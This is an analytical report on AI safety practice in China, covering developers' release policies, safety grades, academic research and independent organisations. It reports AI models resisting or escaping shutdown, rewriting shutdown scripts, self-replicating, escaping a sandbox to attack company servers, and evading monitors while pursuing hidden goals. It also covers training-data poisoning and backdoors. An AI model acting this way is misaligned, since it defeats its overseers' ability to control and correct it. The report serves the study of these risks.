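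At MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tests seem to have directly changed a release. Its M4 model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its internal security. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company also restricted some abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions. Red-teamers who find that a model can attack their employer's servers have a strong argument for caution.

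### The decision to publish weights

DeepSeek's new policy has separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. The company can update or switch off a hosted service, but its filters stay on its own servers when it releases the weights. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek plans to open must therefore undergo tests in all four risk areas without those filters.

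DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. The conditions below come from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
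| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of risk "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, possibly a phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, 凤凰网 lists three options: pausing the release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous ability.

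DeepSeek's ethics committee brings together most of the jobs in this section. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The policy also requires the people who test models to be independent of those who release them. Red-teamers' results influence the tier, and policy and legal staff are represented when the committee decides, but so are product managers, who normally want to launch. ChinaTechNews points out that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, which lets a careful analyst argue for caution but leaves an impatient manager just as much room to overrule them. DeepSeek will publish a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for release, but it does not promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin.

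A more basic weakness of the tiers is that they measure a model against its rivals. If another company publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next one can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The rationale is that a criminal who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. That is plausible for a single release, but if every company applies the same rule, the whole industry's standard falls with each new release.

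Concordia AI found V4 Pro's dangerous abilities to be below the open-weight state of the art in all four areas, so it would probably count as L1 in each, despite the rewritten shutdown scripts. The standard assessment would have to catch that problem, because the tiers miss it.

Other companies mostly delay the release of a model's weights as a safeguard. Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then released its weights in stages, according to Thorbecke. Moonshot waited 12 days between selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing the weights. In July it had announced Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights on the 27th, about 11 days later, Lawfare reported. During such a gap, staff can watch how customers try to misuse the hosted model while the company can still change it. Twelve days is probably long enough to notice a popular way around the safeguards but too short for a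 thorough outside evaluation. Alibaba has gone further and kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

After a model's release, staff have far more control over the hosted service than over downloaded weights. They can study the service's logs, block accounts and improve filters within hours, but with downloaded weights they can only warn users and fix the next version. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen model team and another in the company's security team.

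### The dispute over open weights

DeepSeek describes itself in its documentation as a research team committed to open source, and it still holds that position. In its new policy, it argues that open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour. They also allow security teams to run a model on their own computers, and the wider community to build safety tools. Concordia AI's comparison of guarded and unguarded models illustrates the value of such access, although its testers used an interface.

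There are national motives too. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Beijing supports open weights partly to offset a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders estimate leaves the country about two years behind the United States. That gap is much longer than the lag in model scores, presumably because the two measure different things. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* adds that foreign developers who build on free Chinese models may come to see China more favourably. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect the spread of these models to change which countries depend on whose technology.

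The case against open release is that nobody can undo it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that others can retrain a published model to bypass its safeguards, which creates risks that existing rules and technical protections can't contain. It recommends opening models only when there is credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks, with different levels of access for different models. DeepSeek has now adopted a similar approach, though it starts from a presumption in favour of openness.

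Much of the disagreement is about whether current models help attackers more than defenders, a question that is hardest in cybersecurity. *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Defenders can use such a model to fix their own systems, but an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed the fix. The imbalance could be worse in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software. But withholding one model achieves little if a rival publishes an equivalent a month later.

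Chinese officials have so far accepted the risk. Tech Policy Press infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not regard them as unacceptably dangerous. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize the chance to encourage open source and also warned about the speed of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Cheung and Wang think policy is moving towards a tiered system in which basic abilities could be released freely, frontier abilities would need security reviews, and the most sensitive models could be used only within China. Lawfare predicts tighter limits because someone will eventually use a Chinese open model for a hack that embarrasses the Communist Party.

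### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge

Z.ai was one of the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

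In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) found strong similarities between the pledge and the Seoul text. In both, companies promise to red-team their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can and can't do. The domestic pledge is vaguer about when a company must stop, because its main promises don't include a threshold of intolerable risk.

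Neither document is legally binding or sets a penalty for breaking it. Z.ai had still not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the Seoul deadline. The institute also found that four Western signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul text.

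A pledge may still help a safety team that wants money or more time, because the company's managers have already agreed to the principle in public. DeepSeek published a policy with tiers and a committee almost two years after signing the domestic pledge. 刘 doubts that AI companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with business.

### Grades and safety reports

The AI Safety Index is the most systematic comparison of company practice. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, then graded the companies. The grades for the three Chinese companies are shown here with those of Anthropic, which ranked first.

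| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

On a scale where an A is 4.0, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47, all failing grades, while Anthropic scored 2.66. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received a D the previous winter. The American company xAI (0.65) and the French company Mistral (0.33) also failed. The Chinese companies did best on current harms, the area closest to what Chinese regulation already covers. The reviewers attributed the companies' ratings largely to that regulation and criticised their reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards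 the most extreme risks.

The grades partly measure how much a company publishes and whether it takes part in Western initiatives. The indicators include reporting to a G7 process, the EU's code of practice and support for a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Z.ai filled in the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would score badly, and DeepSeek may be such a company. Still, outsiders have no good reason to give a company credit for tests it hasn't published.

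The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before every release described above as a change in practice. The index recommended that DeepSeek publish a full safety framework and governance structure, and about five months later the company published a summary of one. The index does not grade Tencent, Moonshot or ByteDance.

Safety disclosure seems to have been rare. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026, in which about 31 (3.6%) came with a safety report from the developer. She does not name the analysis or say whether it counted only Chinese models, though her column is about Chinese companies. The total may include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would document. The figure is therefore a rough indication and can't support a comparison between China and the United States.

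Tencent has since set a higher standard with its 81-page system card for Hy4, which includes third-party evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company according to Thorbecke. But Tencent (2026) had published the weights of a preview version, with 770 billion parameters, on 28 August, more than two months before the card appeared. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days".

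### Insiders or outside pressure

Between September and early December 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax all became more careful in some visible way. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. Safety staff at all seven companies are unlikely to have won internal arguments independently within about three months, so something outside the companies probably affected them all.

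The Chinese government is the most likely candidate. By early July, officials had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's summary of a Reuters report. In September, the regulator warned about loss of control and TC260 released the third edition of its framework. New export controls followed in October, and plans for legislation in November. DeepSeek's ethics committee also resembles those required by the industry ministry's April regulation, so that part of its policy may only be there to comply.

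Regulation doesn't explain everything, because no known rule required an 81-page system card or a paid outside test of shutdown resistance. Companies may have done both to show the government that stricter rules are unnecessary. A company that expects a security review of its weights has good reason to design its own procedure first.

The timing fits foreign pressure less well. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions "on the table", as Lawfare reported. Their complaint was about theft, which a safety test does not address. Weaker cyber abilities might make Moonshot look less threatening in Washington, but there is no direct evidence that this was the aim. Foreign example may have mattered more than these threats. American companies had published system cards for years, and Thorbecke counts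 the debate abroad about existential risk among the sources of pressure.

There is little evidence that customers demanded any of this. Foreign businesses that must comply with the EU's AI Act would save work if developers published better tests, although some will still have to do their own, according to ChinaTechNews. Investors are a more plausible influence on DeepSeek. In September the company was reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai after a funding round that valued it at about $74 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). A company about to sell shares has good reasons to document its risks. In 2025 an expert told DIGITIMES that American AI companies published risk reports partly to help them raise money, while Chinese companies kept quiet to protect market confidence.

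Commercial motives can also explain some decisions that look cautious. Alibaba can charge more for a model that nobody can download, so keeping its best version closed is weak evidence that it is concerned about safety. Moonshot removed cyber abilities from a product that programmers pay for, which is better evidence because its customers might have wanted those abilities.

The main evidence that insiders matter is that companies facing the same regulators took different approaches. One limited its training data, another released its weights in stages, and a third hired outside testers. Somebody inside each company chose the method and had the skill to carry it out. DeepSeek's reported 2025 tests also suggest that its staff were ready before the strongest pressure arrived. Leaders may matter most. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, recently called for international cooperation on self-improving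 AI, the kind of attitude that 80,000 Hours considers necessary in a company's leaders.

None of these accounts identifies an employee who persuaded managers to delay or change a release. Most likely, government pressure largely determined when companies acted, while their staff and outside specialists determined what they did. DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote, and Concordia AI also tested DeepSeek's model. If this explanation is right, a good safety engineer makes a difference mostly by improving the tests and safeguards, since a company under pressure would have hired someone for the job anyway. Better evidence of independent influence would be a release that DeepSeek's committee blocked against the product team's wishes when no official had asked it to.

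## Safety research at universities and state-backed laboratories

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, work with outside researchers on safety. Most of these researchers work at universities or state-backed laboratories. They have no power over releases and usually do not see a model until it is public, so their work matters only if a company or ministry uses it.

### What a research post involves

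In a typical university group, a professor chooses the problem and finds the money, while doctoral students build the tests, run the models and go through the results. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is a fairly good example. It has 11 authors, four of whom share first authorship. Most work at Tsinghua University or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and one is at the University of Cambridge. They put 13 models through 400 simulated cases each, a total of 5,200 runs, not counting the supporting tests.

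State-backed laboratories have larger teams than universities and usually more computing power. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 21 authors from several departments produced the February 2026 update of its risk report about two weeks after they stopped testing models. Some people hold posts at both a laboratory and a university, including Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and has a position at Tsinghua.

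A few posts are for people who don't write code. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), by two research assistants at Fudan's governance centre, explains the new edition of that report and its main trends to the centre's readers.

University groups are funded mainly by state research grants, with some money from companies, while state-backed laboratories get their core budgets from central or local government. Private donations make up very little of the funding. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of the state money goes to safety. Universities promote people largely for their publications, so a paper that nobody applies may help a researcher's career more than a test that a company uses without publicizing it.

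### How much research there is

Concordia AI counted about 36 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). This 58% increase is weak evidence of a trend because it compares only two months, and researchers tend to publish in bursts around conference deadlines. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives stronger evidence of growth, from an average of 6 papers a month for most of 2023 to nearly 15 a month in the half-year to May 2024. AI research as a whole also grew quickly over this period, so safety's share may have risen much less.

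According to the 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and kept only those about large general-purpose models or AI models for science. It then looked at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who have usually guided the work. A group counted as "key" if at least one of its members appeared in that position on three or more of the papers. There were 11 such groups in 2024. The 2026 edition has 28, of which 20 are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

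This method leaves out a lot:

- Research on smaller models doesn't count, which removes much of the work on interpretability, because researchers often study small models to find out how large ones might work.
- Concordia AI excludes the protection of model weights and data from theft, as well as autonomous weapons.
- Unpublished work is invisible, including most companies' internal tests and the memos that scholars send to ministries.
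- A slight variation on a known attack counts as much as a year-long experiment.

The threshold for key groups also favours professors who put their names on many papers, and it would exclude a group that published only one study, even an excellent one.

### The main groups

The table describes what some of the best-known groups study. The older examples come from the 2024 edition of Concordia AI's report, and the examples about the agent OpenClaw come from AI Safety in China.

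| Institution | Main subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | Alignment; what models represent internally | Yang Yaodong's work on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model improves a stronger one's answers; a method for reading a model's "beliefs" from its internal activity |
| Tsinghua University | Attacks on models and agents; loss of control | Tests of how altered images mislead chatbots; a security framework for OpenClaw, written with Ant Group |
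| Fudan University | Removing knowledge from models; watermarks; self-replication | A test of safety when models use software tools |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Agents in scientific research; software vulnerabilities | The repair of a flaw in OpenClaw, with CAICT and Nanjing University |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety benchmarks; frontier risks | A benchmark that covers biological harm and cyberattacks; another that includes Chinese values such as harmony |
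| Beijing Academy of AI | Large models and tests of their safety | Conferences that bring together Chinese and foreign researchers |

The Beijing academy is the Shanghai laboratory's closest counterpart in the capital, but it features little in Concordia AI's 2024 survey of notable safety papers. The US government has restricted exports to the academy since 2025. Tsinghua is the hardest to summarize because several groups there work on safety largely independently.

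In 2024, alignment was the most popular subject in Concordia AI's data, and research on the inner workings of frontier models was rare. The counting rule explains part of that gap, but the gap still matters because a behavioural test can't easily reveal whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test.

### The AI-45° Law and the Shanghai risk zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk work starts from a graph in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), with AI capability on one axis and safety on the other. If both improve at the same rate, the path rises at 45 degrees. Yang and colleagues think actual development has fallen well below that line, because developers mostly add safeguards after building a model and finding its weaknesses. They call the result "crippled AI".

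The "law" is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and Yang and colleagues allow some departure from the line. A bigger problem is that capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can measure the angle. The idea is more useful as a reason to set two kinds of limit: red lines for dangers that could be catastrophic and irreversible, and earlier yellow lines to show that a system is approaching them. The paper's five examples of red lines are self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. They come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists.

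In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned this into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. For each risk, assessors consider where people will use the model, where the threat comes from, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. The red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and the yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. Each model then falls into a zone:

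- **Green:** developers can release the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release.
- **Red:** developers should suspend the release, the development of the model, or both.

Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, these lines in principle stay where they are when a competitor publishes a more dangerous model.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 Chinese and foreign models and found none in the red zone. A 2026 paper of the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the seven risk areas with newer models and harder tests.

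| Risk | Result in July 2025 | Main addition in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models below the yellow line | No model completed a full attack across several linked computers |
| Biological and chemical harm | Yellow zone could not be ruled out for most models | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Special training cut the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62% |
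| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Flawed examples making up 1–5% of the training data caused dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All below the yellow line | Agents that built up their own memories and tools drifted towards unsafe shortcuts |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A few models often escaped a simulated shutdown |
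| Collusion between AI systems | No zone assigned | None |

In the biological tests, most models did well enough on hazardous knowledge and laboratory problems that the laboratory could not call them safe without studying more closely how an attacker might use them. It did not find that most models were dangerous. The 2025 report also found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

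According to the update, adding safety reminders to an agent's instructions reduced its unsafe behaviour in some tests but left a substantial risk in most models. A company probably needs more than such reminders to keep a long-running agent safe.

### Results by model on cyberattacks

The update's most detailed comparison of models uses 32 simulated hacking environments. In 17 of them, the model attacks a single vulnerable computer. The others add harmless computers as distractions, require a sequence of attacks, or protect the target with a modern firewall. A model gets up to five attempts at each task. In the overall score, the single-computer tasks count for 20%, those with distractions for 30%, those requiring a sequence of attacks for 30%, and those with a firewall for 20%.

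| Model | Success on single computers | Overall score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 0.35 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.35 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.29 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.24 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | 0.06 | 0.012 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked second on tests of single computers but only sixth overall. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that simple tests can be a poor guide to performance in realistic networks, where a model must first find the vulnerable computers.

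The report gives contradictory results for the protected targets. The text states that no model got past a firewall, but the results table lists one success each in three tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, Claude's overall score should be about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's about 0.21. The order of the ten models would stay the same, but the contradiction leaves it unclear whether AI could beat standard defences in early 2026. The text also names Seed-OSS as the worst performer, although two models scored lower.

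These results are also a minimum. The laboratory acknowledges that a determined attacker might get more out of the models than its testers did, and that in some areas it has no studies of how much a model would help a real person cause harm. The tests cover models available by the end of January 2026, so they provide little evidence of the cyber abilities of the models Chinese companies released last summer and autumn. Neither report includes the laboratory's own InternLM models.

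### The dispute over self-replication

Fudan University produced the best-known Chinese result on loss of control. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues asked two AI systems to create working copies of themselves on a local computer. The system that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and the one that used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 5 of 10. Neither system refused in any trial, and nobody helped them once a trial had begun.

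OpenAI and Google had reported that their own models could not do this. Pan and colleagues used a similar method but gave the models more support for planning. They chose open-weight models because a copy of a closed model would stop working when the company switched off its servers. After early trials on two connected computers, they moved the experiment to an isolated machine for safety.

A second Fudan study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. Some of the 11 used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models were generally better at self-replication.

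The dispute is mostly about the words "surpassed" and "red line". The researchers had instructed the systems to replicate, so the first study shows that they could do so, but not that they would without being told to. The systems also started with their own files and suitable hardware. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration, in which a model gets out of its developer's systems, and adaptation. The Fudan systems didn't have to break out of a secured company network, pay for computing power or hide from anyone trying to stop them. The Fudan paper's warning that AI systems could "form an AI species" goes far beyond its evidence.

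The number of trials is also small, and five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own language model while trying to fix a fault.

Still, the critics' points are weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the first obstacle, exfiltrating the weights, does not apply. The remaining obstacles are mostly the cost of hardware and the chance of being noticed. The lack of refusals was also a useful finding because it suggests that the developers had not trained these models to decline such a request, which developers can change.

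The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. Each agent had to keep an online service running while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of it. The laboratory recorded whether the agent started extra copies and whether it set up a separate copy beyond the reach of the shutdown process. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate copy of this kind in 70% of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20% each. Of the 21 model versions, 14 never did, though many of them started copies that the process could still shut down.

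The laboratory describes the separate copies as escapes. That is probably too strong, because the instructions made continuous service the agent's main task, and a separate copy was the correct way to provide it. The more worrying result is that some agents started more copies than they needed, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 80% of trials. All the models in this test date from May 2025 or earlier, although the update appeared in February 2026.

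Officials were worried about AI that copies itself before either group published. The first edition of the national safety framework mentioned it three months before the first Fudan paper came out. The Fudan studies may have made the idea more credible in Beijing.

### Tsinghua's score for loss of control

Huang and colleagues try to solve a problem common to all this work. Each test of self-replication, deception or hacking measures only one warning sign. Nobody knows how to combine the results, and waiting for an actual loss of control to find out would defeat the purpose of testing.

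They borrow an idea from criminology, which explains harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak supervision. Their three factors are:

- **Misaligned motive:** curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
- **Harm-enabling capability:** working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
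- **Monitoring evasion:** recognising the situation it is in, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, and sabotage of controls.

These make 13 aspects in total, which the team measures with 29 tasks, most of them from existing benchmarks. It combines the results into a score for each factor and then multiplies the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the scores matters because the danger requires motive, capability and evasion together. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a model with 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for evasion gets 0.081, while a model with 0.5 for all three gets 0.125. An average would rank the first model as much more dangerous (0.63 against 0.5). Multiplication ranks it lower because a monitor would nearly always catch it.

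To check the score, the team built 20 scenarios in sealed simulations, with 20 variations of each. In some, an agent undermines a rival agent or pursues a hidden goal while appearing to obey. In others, several agents work together to get around a restriction. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful goal and fooled a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1.

Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It fell to 0.57 when the team compared individual scenarios instead of averages, so the score is much better at ranking models than at predicting what a model will do in a particular situation.

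GPT-5.2 had a low failure rate and Gemini 3 Pro a higher one, although their capabilities were similar. The team attributes the difference to how well each model evaded monitoring. This is a good argument against judging risk by capability alone, as DeepSeek roughly does with its tiers.

With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95 rather than the reported 0.84, and five of the models are closely related Qwen models. More seriously, the team built each scenario from the same aspects that make up the score. The result shows that cheap tests of the parts predict an expensive test of the whole, which is useful for a laboratory with a small budget, but it doesn't yet show that either test predicts what happens outside a simulation. A stronger monitor would also catch more of the failures and might change the ranking.

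The findings of the study and the Shanghai update seem to conflict on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Huang and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen models increased both their capabilities and misaligned motives. In the Shanghai shutdown test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped 40% of the time with extended reasoning and 70% without it, and reasoning models were also more restrained in the laboratory's earlier replication experiment. The two teams tested different models on different tasks, so both could be right, but developers can't assume that more reasoning makes a model safer or more dangerous.

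The last part of the study covers alignment in the strict sense. The team uses the scores to find a model's weak points, trains the model further on examples chosen to correct its motives, and adds an outside monitor to deal with evasion. The team reports that this lowered failure rates while preserving the models' general performance. For an open-weight model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, the extra training looks more valuable than the monitor, because an outside monitor, like a filter, doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

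### Comparison with foreign research

Chinese safety research now covers much the same subjects as research abroad and uses much the same methods. According to the newsletter Import AI in 2025, the Shanghai laboratory's findings resembled those of Western laboratories, including early signs of deception and self-replication. The laboratory ran some of its tests on software from the British government's AI testing institute. Fudan copied most of its method from OpenAI and Google, and Tsinghua's scenarios draw on work by Anthropic and by Apollo Research, a British testing group.

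Chinese groups may mainly follow work done elsewhere, but the Tsinghua study is an exception. METR, an American testing organisation, and Anthropic were describing risk in terms of means, motive and opportunity at about the same time, and the Tsinghua team went further by turning the idea into a score that others can check. Some Chinese work has also won recognition abroad. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put a ByteDance paper on removing knowledge from models on its list of the best safety papers of 2023. A Tsinghua web page that lists the Shanghai report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" without naming any.

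In 2024, Concordia AI judged the quality of key research groups by their senior researchers' records. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one senior researcher had been nominated for a best-paper award or ranked among the most-cited 2% in the field. This measure reflects the researchers' earlier careers more than their safety work, as Concordia AI partly concedes.

The Shanghai update contains contradictions that a careful editor should have caught, and Fudan claimed more than its small experiment could support. Tsinghua's November 2026 paper included Kimi K2.5 among its models, although Moonshot had already released K3 and K3.1 Pro. Slow publication is a problem for academics everywhere, but university groups also normally have to wait for a model's release, while people inside a developer can study it during training and some government institutes get early access.

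The best Chinese papers look comparable to good academic work abroad. They probably don't match the most thorough tests by leading American developers or the British institute. The main reason is probably limited access, since the researchers clearly have the skills.

### Whether companies and ministries use it

The Shanghai framework is the clearest sign that this research is being used. DeepSeek refers to the framework's red lines. In November 2026, three employees of Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua, and five people from Concordia AI contributed to a similar document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Helping to write a general framework is a step towards the one Z.ai promised in Seoul, but it doesn't commit the company to hold back a model.

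University research also reaches companies through joint projects. Ant Group worked with Tsinghua on the security of AI agents, and researchers from Tencent's WeChat joined Peking University in a study of hidden "backdoors" that make an agent misbehave on a secret signal. Company staff who take part in such a project learn the method as they work, whereas they would have to find time to read and try a method from an outside paper.

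There is less sign that companies train their models with the remedies academics propose. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control stagnated. Safety against loss of control should have improved too if developers had widely adopted the research on deception and self-preservation. Developers probably have little commercial reason to fix a weakness that few regulators or customers check for.

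Research reaches ministries mostly through researchers who also work with regulators. The AI-45° paper has four authors, including Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety group, and Wang Yingchun, who wrote the commentary on the national framework for the regulator's website. Shanghai Jiao Tong's contribution to the OpenClaw repair went through CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and are written in the expectation that security researchers will test open models, according to The Straits Times. University groups could do some of that work.

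These routes favour a few well-connected institutions. The director of the Shanghai laboratory can put a doctoral student's result before the standards committee, while a student with an equally good result at a provincial university may only be able to publish it. Someone choosing between research posts therefore has reason to ask about a group's working ties to a developer or a standards body, as well as its publication record.

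## Independent organisations, translation and funding

China has at least seven developers of highly capable open-weight models, but very few people there work on AI safety outside companies, universities and state-backed institutions. The best-known independent organisation is Concordia AI. The Intellisia Institute, an international relations think tank, publishes a weekly update on AI, according to 80,000 Hours. An AI safety hub launched in Beijing in July 2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China* from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host attended the launch.

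### Why there are so few

A Chinese nonprofit registers with the civil affairs authorities and usually needs a government body to sponsor it. Officials have little to gain from sponsoring a small group that works on a politically sensitive technology. The group can register as a company instead, but then it can't raise money as a charity and has to rely mostly on contracts for income.

In 2023 lawmakers amended Article 4 of the Charity Law to state that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, EconoTimes reports. The amendment gives officials another reason to object to a charity that embarrasses them, though it doesn't forbid any kind of AI research.

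The Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, makes foreign money hard to use. To run or finance activities in China, a foreign nonprofit must either register an office there or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. If it uses a partner, the money must go through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. An American foundation that wants to support two researchers in Beijing therefore probably needs a Chinese institution to handle the paperwork and deal with the police, who administer the law. A university can do this far more easily than a new group can, so foreign money tends to go to institutions that already have funding.

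There is also little demand for independent work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a separate research priority. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from May 2026, Sheehan argues that Chinese companies already have so many legal duties that they don't add voluntary tests for frontier risks, whereas American companies had few duties and put their effort into such tests. A Chinese company with these duties will pay for help with a legal filing before it pays to test whether its model resists shutdown.

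### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI. His profile for a conference in Singapore, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), calls it a "social enterprise", while Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a "startup". Neither term specifies its legal form, because Chinese law has no separate category for social enterprises, which can be companies or nonprofits. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI safety. He is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group.

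Nobody seems to have published figures for Concordia AI's income or staff. One known source of income is the fee DeepSeek paid for its risk assessment, but the amount is not known. The English newsletter appears to depend on very few people. Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all eight signed posts that Concordia AI published between late May and late October 2026, five of them with Erik Lindblad.

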